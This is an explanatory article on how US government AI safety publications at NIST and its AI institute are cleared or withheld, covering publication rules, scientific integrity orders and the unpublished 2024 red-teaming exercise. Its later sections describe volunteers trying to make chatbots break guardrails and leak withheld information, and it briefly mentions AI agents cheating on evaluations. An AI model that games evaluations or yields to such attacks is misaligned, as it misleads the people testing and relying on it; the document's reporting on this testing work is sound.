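# Political clearance and withheld publications of US government AI safety research

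## NIST, its AI institute and the documents they publish

The US government tests artificial intelligence (AI) models and writes guidance on their risks mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce, and a small AI institute inside NIST. Some of their work is not published. In October 2024 NIST held a red-teaming exercise in which participants tried to make AI systems misbehave, but it did not publish the finished report. In 2025 the second Trump administration removed "AI safety" and fairness from the wording of NIST's AI work. In June 2026, according to press reports, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of AI models. All three episodes raise the question of political clearance, the approval or refusal of a publication by political appointees or the White House,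 as distinct from technical and editorial review.

### An agency without regulatory power

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and most of its work has little to do with AI. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their measurements, and keeps a national database of software vulnerabilities. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) put its staff at roughly 3,400.

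NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone, keep a model off the market or require a company to test one. Its AI guidance becomes binding only when someone with authority makes it so, as Congress can in a statute or a government buyer can in its purchasing terms. The institute already has a role in purchasing, under an agreement listed by NIST to help the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, evaluate AI systems during procurement.

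The Trump administration has wanted to keep things this way. At his confirmation hearing in early 2025, Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, praised NIST's standards work in cybersecurity and asked for the same "light-touch model" in AI. That May he described a place where companies could have a model checked, and added "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance was still arguing for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

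The institute's position is weaker than NIST's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from mid-2026, pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute, and that no statute defines its responsibilities. A Commerce Secretary can therefore rename it and give it new tasks by announcement, and one has already done so. Transformer put the institute's funding for the year at about $15 million and estimated that its British counterpart had almost six times as much.

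NIST and the institute have no legal powers, so they influence companies only to the extent that people read and believe their work. A company will adopt a test method, or a hospital will rely on an evaluation to choose a model, if it thinks the results would have been the same under a different president. The institute can also advise officials in private, but one case suggests that such advice can have little effect. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026, the institute had apparently run its own tests only days before, and in Transformer's judgement those tests had little influence on the decision.

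### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the UK's AI Safety Summit, days after Biden signed an executive order that gave the Department of Commerce new duties on AI. According to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute's mission was to "mitigate the risks of AI and harness its benefits". It was to write guidelines, test models, and work with business, civil society and allied governments.

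The institute worked on national security from early on. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, joined to design tests of the most advanced models, with a focus on capabilities that worry security officials. He had previously run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended. On 20 November 2024 the institute became chair of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which also included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members would develop new tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

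Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute outlived the order, though for a while few expected it to. In February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 probationary NIST employees, including most of the institute's staff, and Meyer wrote that the institute was "effectively done for". At the end of May, the institute's planned new name still included the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two unnamed sources for the planned name, one of whom had seen a draft press release that left the institute's duties largely unchanged.

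Five days later, Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (ARI, 2025), a notice published the day after the announcement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, dates it to Tuesday 3 June 2025. Slides that NIST (2025) prepared that month describe CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Much of the task list carried over from before: guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. CAISI was also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

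That second set of duties is relevant to the office's neutrality, because it promotes American AI abroad and also publishes evaluations of Chinese models. A reader in a third country has good reason to want the methods and data behind those evaluations as well as the conclusions. The promotional duties had become prominent by March 2026, when NIST (2026) showed its advisers five focus areas. The first was spreading the adoption of AI through the US economy, and the second was shaping the international environment in favour of American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting US AI from adversaries.

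The White House removed one CAISI director in April 2026 after four days, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that the next had resigned after three months. In June, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the lead on secure deployment of frontier models to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, rather than to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Transformer reported that CAISI kept testing models throughout these changes.

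The institute's latest name comes from "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the rule covers websites, official correspondence, policy documents and reports, so it extends to technical publications. The order reuses the existing legal definition of AI, although outside government "superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond human ability. Agencies received no deadline and need not alter documents they had already issued, according to *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), so older NIST texts still use "AI" and "CAISI".

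NIST complied quickly on its main website. Its long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and NIST last edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The institute's home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, doesn't say when the institute was renamed. The new name was in use by 24 November, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a CAISSI draft. If the renaming followed from the order, as the wording strongly suggests, it happened in the eight weeks between the order and that date.

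The mission hardly changed this time. CAISSI's task list repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards, while the current one refers only to "NIST staff". That laboratory runs its own AI programme, separate from the institute.

### What the two publish

NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of 2023, voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying and managing the risks of their AI systems. A 2024 companion, NIST AI 600-1, lists the risks of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), including invented facts and help with weapons, and suggests responses to each. NIST usually issues guidance as a draft first. The November 2026 draft covers how to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with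 a model's help than without it, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Outsiders would notice if NIST dropped a document after releasing the draft, but they may not know about one it dropped earlier.

Technical reports set out methods and findings. In a recent one, NIST AI 800-3, the agency argued that the statistics of language-model tests would be sounder if testers stated which statistical model they use to analyse the results. NIST AI 800-4 describes how practitioners monitor AI systems after release, based on workshops and a literature review. Technical reports can also cover work with human participants. NIST has a programme for such tests, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which can include red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave.

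A model evaluation is narrower and more sensitive, since it gives results for a named product. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the institute didn't need the developers' permission. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the government tests a model before its developer releases it. NIST lists one that the American and British institutes carried out together under Biden. These evaluations require access from the developer, which provides it under a voluntary agreement and can withdraw. The institute therefore has a practical reason, apart from any political one, to be more careful with what it publishes about American companies than about Chinese ones.

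The institute also has a research blog, where staff write up narrower technical problems; one post describes how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

The institute shares some results only with the developer or with other agencies, such as the members of TRAINS, which numbered more than ten by May 2026. Some of these private findings are published in the "system card" that a developer releases with a new model. Transformer observed that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. It took this as a sign that the British institute was doing the job better. That may be right, but developers decide what goes into their cards, so a missing credit does not prove that CAISI found nothing.

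Outside organisations collaborate with NIST under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract for research with a federal laboratory. CAISI signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit. A consortium of companies, universities and non-profits also works with NIST on AI under CRADAs. NIST called it the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when it relaunched the consortium with six task groups and a focus on AI innovation and adoption. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help the institute by early 2024, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not.

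### Four reasons for not publishing

A withheld publication is a finished or nearly finished document that an agency does not release, whatever the reason. Some reasons are ordinary. For example, the work may not be ready because reviewers have found errors or the people who knew the data have left. An agency may also withhold a document because it contains a company's confidential information, most obviously when the tests concerned a model the company had not yet released.

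A third reason is that the content could be dangerous. The institute concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a full account of how testers got a model to help in any of these areas could serve as instructions. CAISI's stated mission covers unclassified evaluations, so staff often have to judge the danger themselves rather than rely on a classification marking.

The fourth reason is political. A finding may embarrass the administration or a company close to it, or the subject may have fallen out of favour at the White House. An elected government is entitled to choose what its agencies study in future, but withholding a result that staff have already obtained is harder to defend, because the public has paid for the work and other people may be acting as if no such result exists.

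These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside, and more than one may apply. A report on a dangerous capability in an American model could be both hazardous and embarrassing, and an official can cite a company's confidentiality while worrying about headlines. The first three reasons usually don't require withholding a whole document, because staff can finish the work, ask the company for consent, or cut the risky passages and publish the rest. When a document remains unpublished although those remedies were available, a political motive becomes a likelier explanation, though neglect would look much the same. The following sections discuss which of the four reasons applies to each withheld publication, and whether the evidence for it is a document, a named witness or an anonymous source.

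### Main events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework |
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the AI Safety Institute |
| July 2024 | NIST publishes NIST AI 600-1 |
| October 2024 | NIST holds the red-teaming exercise whose report it does not publish |
| 20 November 2024 | The institute launches the TRAINS taskforce |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI |
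| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removes CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department takes down a web section on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer; NIST renames the consortium |
| June 2026 | The administration stops CAISI from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer; Trump signs an order on frontier models |
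| July 2026 | CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigns |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" |
| By 24 November 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

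## How a NIST document is cleared for release

When a researcher at the institute drafts a technical report, a supervisor, a group of NIST reviewers, the institute's leadership, the head of NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House may all have a say in whether it is published. Published rules describe what the supervisor, the reviewers, the head of NIST and the department may do, but none appears to give the institute's leadership or the White House a formal role. Any influence those two have therefore comes from their ordinary authority over other officials.

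The main rule is Department Administrative Order (DAO) 219-1, the Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), which is still in force. The Department of Commerce's *Updates* lists orders changed from January 2022 to October 2026, and DAO 219-1 is not among them. The department's new scientific integrity order of August 2026 also lists the 2008 text among the rules it does not change. DAO 219-1 refers staff to a companion order on producing publications, DAO 219-4, but the department revoked that order in November 2016, according to an older list, the Department of Commerce's *Recent Updates*.

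### The supervisor's first decision

The author's immediate supervisor decides what kind of document the report is, which largely determines how it is cleared. Under DAO 219-1, a "Fundamental Research Communication" has the lightest clearance requirements. Staff must have prepared it as part of their official work, and it must present the products of basic or applied research of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish. It may not contain proprietary or classified information, or anything else that a federal statute restricts. If it "also includes matters of policy, budget, or management", it is instead an "Official Communication", over which the department's political staff have far more control.

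When the Department of Commerce issued the policy, it called this exemption for research "unambiguous" in a question-and-answer sheet. PEER (2010), an advocacy group for public employees who work on the environment, called it "limited", which better describes how it applies to NIST's work on AI. A paper on the statistics of language-model tests is plainly research, but NIST AI 600-1 is harder to classify because an official could describe its suggested responses to risks as policy. An evaluation of an unreleased American model may contain the developer's confidential information, which disqualifies it from the exemption until staff remove that information. A supervisor, or someone putting pressure on a supervisor, can therefore deny a report the exemption without changing its findings.

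An author who disagrees with the supervisor's decision can appeal to the head of NIST and then to the Deputy Secretary of Commerce.

### Review inside NIST

NIST's Editorial Review Board must approve every scientific or technical manuscript with a NIST author before it goes to a publisher. According to NIST, five people typically read the paper: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a board member who sponsors it. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. The review criteria include whether the data support the conclusions, whether the authors have given the uncertainty of their measurements, and whether the presentation is clear and unbiased, but not how the White House might react to the findings.

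NIST does not evaluate commercial products unless a formal agreement provides for it, and it asks authors to avoid trade names where they can. Yet the institute has evaluated named Chinese models without any agreement with their developers. An agreement with another agency may satisfy the rule, or these evaluations may go through a different channel, in which case the protections described here may not apply to them.

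According to NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*, whose text dates from about 2011, a board that rejects a paper must give recommendations, and it will approve the paper if the author accepts them. An author who disagrees can argue the case with the chair and, as a last resort, appeal through the director of the author's laboratory to the NIST Director. The Director can overrule the board, but NIST must then inform the board. This safeguard is useful because the Director, a presidential appointee, could otherwise reverse a technical judgement without the reviewers knowing.

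When NIST does work for another organisation, the 2011 text also requires the laboratory director to approve any agreement that delays publication by more than three months after the technical work ends, or limits publication in some other way.

NIST has since streamlined many of the peer-review steps, according to the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025). *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of how well NIST staff understood the new policy and what they thought of it. NIST keeps the governing directive, NIST O 1801.00, on its internal network, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it still allows an appeal to the Director.

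### The head of NIST, the department and the White House

The head of the "operating unit" (Commerce's term for a bureau such as NIST), or someone the head has designated, gives formal approval. NIST confusingly uses the same term for its own laboratories. DAO 219-1's most important protection for research communications is that a bureau's procedures may not let approval or refusal depend on "the policy, budget, or management implications of the research". The head of NIST should notify the press office in advance where appropriate, but press staff may help only with presentation, style and logistics, and cannot stop a report's release.

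Official communications have much weaker protection. Anything intended for the media, including every news release, needs approval from both the bureau head and a public affairs office. The Office of Public Affairs, part of the Secretary's office, decides which official communications go out nationwide. Material for other audiences normally needs only the bureau head's approval, although staff should also send it to public affairs if the subject is controversial or likely to attract the press. Public affairs staff still may not alter the scientific substance, but the ban on refusing for policy reasons does not cover official communications. An appointee who blocked one because it embarrassed the administration would be ignoring the order's general commitment to prompt and complete release, but would not be breaking any specific prohibition.

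A technical report may also be cleared as research even though public affairs declines to issue the news release. The report is then posted on a NIST web page, but few people know about it.

DAO 219-1 gives the White House no role. However, it does not authorise the release of information that is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), as many internal drafts are, or that is restricted by an executive order or "other Executive Branch" policy. If officials treated a White House instruction not to publish as such a policy, they could argue that it overrode DAO 219-1's protections.

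Under DAO 219-1, officials can refuse clearance without putting the refusal in writing. If the author asks for the reason, they must give it within two business days. The author has 45 days to file a written appeal and should then receive a written ruling within two business days.

| Step | Who decides | Reasons for a refusal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the category | Immediate supervisor | On request | Head of NIST, then the Deputy Secretary |
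| Editorial review (text of about 2011) | Editorial Review Board | Always, with recommendations | Board chair, then the NIST Director |
| Approving a research communication | Head of NIST or a designee | On request | Senior career employee at NIST |
| Approving an official communication | Head of NIST, with public affairs for media material | On request | Ends with the Deputy Secretary |
| Institute leadership | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |
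| White House | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |

The appeal for research is the best of these because it goes to a career employee whose job does not depend on the administration. But an author can use it only if their supervisor has classed the work as research.

### What the scientific integrity policies add

A scientific integrity policy is an agency's set of rules against altering or suppressing research for political reasons. NIST has had one since 2013. *Scientific Integrity* (2019), the version from the first Trump administration, prohibits NIST management from concealing, censoring or suppressing valid research. It makes exceptions for contracts, privacy, proprietary information and national security, and it recognises that Congress, the department and NIST's managers may choose which research programmes to pursue.

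The next version, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), is stricter. It explicitly covers political appointees, and it defines political interference as interference by political officials, or for political motives or partisan advantage. It requires clearance procedures to "expressly forbid censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression of objective communication of data and results". The ban on delay was the important addition, because an official can usually keep a report from being published by delaying it, without refusing clearance.

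The Commerce Department adopted a department-wide integrity order, DAO 216-23, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. By August 2025 it had paused the order. It said the January text required an integrity officer in every bureau and enforced "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in hiring scientists and producing data. The department expected to have a replacement by the end of 2025, but the new version took effect on 19 August 2026, together with a separate order on "Gold Standard Science". The integrity order was therefore on hold in June 2026, when the administration reportedly stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments.

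The replacement, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), covers everyone in the department who conducts, manages or handles science, including political appointees. It prohibits research misconduct (fabrication, falsification and plagiarism) and other violations of scientific integrity, which it defines as honesty, objectivity and transparency in conducting, using and communicating science. It has no clause on suppression, delay or political interference.

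A complaint about a withheld report would have to rely on those general terms. Falsification includes leaving out results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". An official who cut an awkward finding from a report before publishing it might have committed falsification. Withholding the whole report is harder to describe that way, because nothing misleading enters the record. The complainant could instead argue that withholding the report violates transparency, but the strength of that argument would depend heavily on who judged it.

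### What Executive Order 14303 changed

On 23 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14303, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It defines good federal science by nine qualities, including reproducibility, openness about error and unbiased peer review. The dispute is over what the order did to existing integrity policies and whom it put in charge of enforcing them. Few scientists would object to the nine qualities themselves.

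The order put each agency back under the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended, until the agency issued an updated policy. Agency heads also had to reconsider policies from the Biden years and promptly revoke documents issued under Biden's January 2021 memorandum on scientific integrity. NIST's 2024 policy appears to be one of those documents, because its revision history records changes made to meet the memorandum. If NIST followed the order exactly, it went back to its 2019 policy, which bans suppression but lacks the 2024 policy's explicit ban on unreasonable delay and does not name political appointees.

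It is unclear whether NIST did so. In August 2025 the agency was still updating its directives to include the nine qualities. By then it had removed a sentence from its programme page that listed "protection from inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity, though the page still described research free from political allegiances as NIST policy. Whichever version of the policy applies now, it is not allowed to conflict with the Commerce order of 2026 or with Executive Order 14303.

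The change in enforcement is clearer. Under NIST's 2024 policy, staff took complaints to an integrity officer at NIST, who reported to the associate director for laboratory programmes, a career official. Executive Order 14303 requires a "senior appointee", meaning a presidential appointee or a non-career executive, to oversee each agency's process for handling alleged violations. Unless a law provides otherwise, that process is the only way to handle them.

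Commerce has carried this out by creating a department-wide integrity officer who reports to the Deputy Secretary. If the Secretary names nobody, the Deputy Secretary or a designee does the job. NIST can still investigate complaints under its own procedures if those are consistent with the two orders, but it must send the department's officer a confidential report twice a year. For bureaus without procedures, the officer has 14 days to decide whether a complaint deserves an investigation. If it does, the officer picks five department employees, who have up to 120 days to investigate. The officer then makes the final determination.

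The Deputy Secretary also hears the last appeal in most disputes under DAO 219-1. If an author believes that appointees blocked a report for political reasons, the same political appointee, or someone who reports to that appointee, could therefore make the final decision under both routes. The exception is a complaint against someone whom the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's office supervises directly, which the integrity officer must refer to the department's inspector general.

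One part of Executive Order 14303 requires agencies to release, in a timely manner, the data, analyses and conclusions that they reasonably expect to have a "clear and substantial effect" on important public policies or private-sector decisions. An evaluation that helps hospitals or government buyers choose an AI system would seem to qualify. Agencies must also release the scientific models they used to produce this information, and staff need the agency head's written permission to withhold those models under FOIA's exemption for internal deliberations.

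In practice the duty may be weak. The agency decides which of its scientific information counts as influential, and NIST said in a notice archived in 2013 that it produced none under the White House budget office's definition at the time. The agency head also has "sole and exclusive discretion" over how far the order applies to national security functions, so a Commerce Secretary could plausibly exempt much of the institute's testing on national security grounds. Nobody can sue to enforce the order.

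The administration defends these changes by arguing that federal science was already political. The order cites school-reopening guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that incorporated edits from a teachers' union. It also cites the use of an unlikely coal-heavy scenario to forecast climate change, and a fisheries ruling that was based on a worst-case projection for right whales and overturned by a federal appeals court. On this view, the integrity policies that agencies wrote and enforced themselves had failed to keep advocacy out of research, and someone who answers to an elected president should be responsible for fixing that.

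The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has been the order's most persistent critic. It argued in *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* that going back to the old policies would weaken protection against political interference. In *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity*, it objected that the White House was telling agencies to rescind any integrity policy adopted after 19 January 2021. A year after the signing, Barbati-Dajches (2026) concluded in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* that the order had weakened protections across the government.

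At NIST, the critics are right about enforcement and partly right about the rest. The 2019 policy already banned suppression, so returning to it would still give researchers some protection, but they would lose the clause that best fits a report held without a decision. The administration's examples are also a poor argument for its remedy. If a health agency's leaders let a political ally edit its guidance, giving political leaders control of integrity complaints makes that easier to repeat, whichever party is in office.

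### The Hurricane Dorian case

The Commerce Department's rules have had one prominent test, at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the National Weather Service. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the south-eastern United States, Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. Shortly afterwards the weather service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, told the public that the state would feel no impact. The forecasters did not need approval, because DAO 219-1 exempts authorised weather service staff from formal clearance when they give out routine weather information. Five days later NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms.

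After complaints under its integrity policy, NOAA commissioned an inquiry from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit chartered by Congress. In June 2020 NOAA released the panel's finding that two officials had violated the policy by leaving the Birmingham forecasters out of the drafting of a statement about the forecasters' own work. The officials were Neil Jacobs, the acting head of NOAA, and Julie Kay Roberts, its deputy chief of staff and communications director at the time of the statement. In a separate report that summer, the Commerce Department's inspector general traced the statement to senior department officials responding to a request from the White House. The inspector general also complained that the department was delaying that report by claiming that parts of it were privileged.

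The findings led to recommendations about training and procedures, and neither official received formal punishment. Jacobs stayed on as acting head until the end of Trump's first term, and the Senate confirmed him as NOAA's administrator in October 2025.

NOAA's rules were stronger than the ones that now cover the whole department. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Quick Guide to the NOAA Scientific Integrity Policy* (2024) explains that the later version of NOAA's policy includes a right to communicate findings without interference or censorship. The policy also has a code of ethics for people who supervise and manage science (NOAA, 2024). Even so, the 2019 case took nine months to reach a finding, which was against NOAA's officials rather than the people above them who had wanted the statement.

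The Commerce order of 2026 improves on that last point, at least on paper. It binds political appointees throughout the department, and complaints about the Secretary's immediate staff would go to the inspector general. It still does not cover White House staff. The Dorian investigators also had an advantage they would not have with a withheld report, because the forecast and the statement attacking it were both public and anyone could compare them.

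### What falls outside the rules

The rules work best against an open refusal. DAO 219-1 prohibits a manager from rejecting a finished research paper because its conclusions are politically awkward, and it gives the author an appeal to a career employee. It also prohibits a press officer from rewriting the findings, even in an official communication, so an official who wanted to avoid trouble would avoid both actions.

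Delay is much safer, because DAO 219-1 calls for approval of official work "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. It does set one for work-related writing that employees do in a personal capacity, which the department must finish reviewing within 14 days, without exception.

A report that nobody schedules for release is even harder to challenge. An appeal under DAO 219-1 has to identify a specific decision and the person who made it, and the 45 days run from that decision. If a manager says only that this is not a good moment, there may be no decision to identify. The author could demand a formal refusal, but that means confronting the people who control future assignments. NIST's 2024 ban on unreasonable delay would have covered this situation, so the doubt about its status matters for cases such as the 2024 red-teaming report.

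A general instruction to stop publishing some class of research communications would be difficult to reconcile with the ban on policy-based refusals, since officials would be rejecting papers they had not read. They could avoid the ban by treating model evaluations as official communications, or by citing national security. They could also cancel a project before it produced results without using either argument, because even the 2019 integrity policy lets managers and the department set research priorities.

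Staff cannot privately publish almost any report written on the job, because DAO 219-1 does not allow them to prepare a private publication in working hours or with government resources. But the order does not apply to material for Congress, and the statutes attached to it protect an employee's right to give information to members and committees. They also protect whistleblowers who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", provided that no law or secrecy order forbids the disclosure. Under current law, a researcher with a shelved report has a clearer right to take it to a congressional committee than to get it published.

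## The 2024 red-teaming exercise and what its report found

The red-teaming report that NIST finished but did not publish was based on a two-stage competition. In September and October 2024, several hundred volunteers across the United States tried online to make chatbots break their rules. Some of the highest scorers then attacked AI products in person at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), held in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October.

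Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation non-profit, recruited the volunteers and organised both stages. The online stage was part of the pilot of ARIA, the human-participant testing programme of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence was also a NIST associate and co-wrote the pilot's design document, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024).

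*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account of both stages, names NIST as the partner for the online stage but credits the Arlington stage to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The partner's identity was easy to infer. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* had reported in August 2024 that NIST and Humane Intelligence were recruiting for an in-person event at the same conference, and the organisers' paper thanks "our colleagues at NIST".

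### The online stage

Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could enrol. Humane Intelligence invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers, because it thought companies' own red teams were too uniform and too attached to the developer's idea of what counts as harm. Kennedy and colleagues put enrolment at 457, while a participant who reached the second stage wrote of "over 500" in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*. The figure of 457 is probably more accurate because the organisers had the enrolment records, but neither figure shows how many people finished.

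Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at the time, and her colleagues replaced each risk the volunteers tested with a harmless stand-in, so that NIST could study how a safeguard fails without handling weapons information or real people's data. Schwartz told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology, that her team had chosen the underlying risks from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's list of generative AI risks.

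| Scenario | What the system should do | Example of a failure | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series up to a chosen episode | It reveals a later plot twist | Access to private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to a person's diet | It suggests food the person is allergic to | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip from accurate facts | It invents a landmark | False statements made with confidence |

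A "test packet" for each scenario set out what the system was allowed to reveal and what it had to withhold. Under the plan, red teamers would submit their attacks to trained assessors, who would decide whether each one had succeeded. A system could also fail by withholding something it was allowed to share, so it couldn't pass by refusing every request.

Results from the stand-ins may not apply to dangerous requests, because developers train their models heavily to refuse help with weapons and have little reason to train them to keep quiet about television plots. A chatbot that gives away an ending has failed to follow an instruction to withhold information, which is useful to know, but it might still refuse a request for something dangerous.

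Participants' accounts suggest that the online stage was also somewhat loosely controlled. The organisers had given the three language models pseudonyms, but according to one tester's blog post, *ARIA AI “Red Team” Challenge*, the models identified themselves as Google's Gemini, a model from OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude after one or two questions. The participant who went on to Arlington also found it "very easy" to uncover a model's identity, according to an earlier post, *Red Teaming*. Chatbots' claims about who made them are unreliable, but a tester who believes them may try attacks that worked on that company's models before.

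The first tester also found that nothing enforced the limit of ten prompts per dialogue. The tester had practised on the television model beforehand without submitting the results, and any success rate based on submitted dialogues would miss such practice. One blog post is weak evidence, and this one dates the challenge to late October, although *Red Teaming* gave 9 October as the closing date. Still, the problems it describes are common in open competitions.

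### NIST's results from the wider pilot

NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, almost ten months into the second Trump administration, so it did not withhold everything from the programme. The report, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, covers seven applications from five organisations, whereas the organisers' paper, by Kennedy and colleagues, mentions three language models. The figures probably describe different things, because the organisers' paper is about the red-teaming event, while NIST's pilot also included scripted tests and sessions of normal use. According to a set of NIST slides, also titled *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a second phase of the pilot was planned for December 2024.

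Annotators for the pilot examined 508 dialogues from all three kinds of test. If each of the 457 volunteers had completed the three scenarios once, the red teaming alone would have produced 1,371 dialogues. Either many volunteers dropped out, NIST annotated only some of the dialogues, or its sample came mostly from other testers.

The annotation figures are useful because they include both failures and successes. NIST (2025) recorded 185 "yes" and 445 "no" answers to whether an application had violated its guardrail (the rule about what to share and what to withhold), so violations made up 29% of the clear answers. A separate set of judgements, which it calls calibrated, presumably because the annotators had first agreed on how to apply the rules, had 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, or 18% violations. This large gap suggests that the rate depends a good deal on how the judges read the rules,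 although the two sets may cover different dialogues.

In the uncalibrated set, trained annotators applying rules about recipes, travel and television also answered "unable to determine" 111 times, in 15% of the cases where they reached the question.

NIST then combined the annotators' labels with the testers' questionnaire answers into the Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 where a higher number means more risk. The report gives three examples.

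| Application and task | Scripted test | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Application B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Application C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Only the travel planner did worst when people were trying to break it. The television application scored worse with ordinary users, and the meal planner did worst on a fixed script of eight prompts. These scores are rough, and *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method, does not rank the models because the pilot's results did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also warns against comparing one application with another. If the pattern held up in a larger test, it would mean that red teaming alone can miss failures that people run into without trying.

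### The Arlington stage

The CAMLIS exercise used real products. Companies applied to have their systems tested, and the organisers chose among them. Axios reported that a system had to be for workplace use, such as coding or automating office processes, and that its operator had to accept testing for a variety of problems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* names the four that took part:

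- Llama, Meta's open-weight language model
- Anote, a platform for AI modelling
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, a company that is now part of Cisco

According to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise aimed to find weaknesses in each system and in its owner's security. It also aimed to find out whether NIST AI 600-1, which NIST had published only three months earlier, was a useful framework for this kind of testing. The red teamers worked in two teams through a dedicated testing interface. They first tried to produce outputs that fell under six of the framework's risk categories, then assessed how useful each category had been for testing each system.

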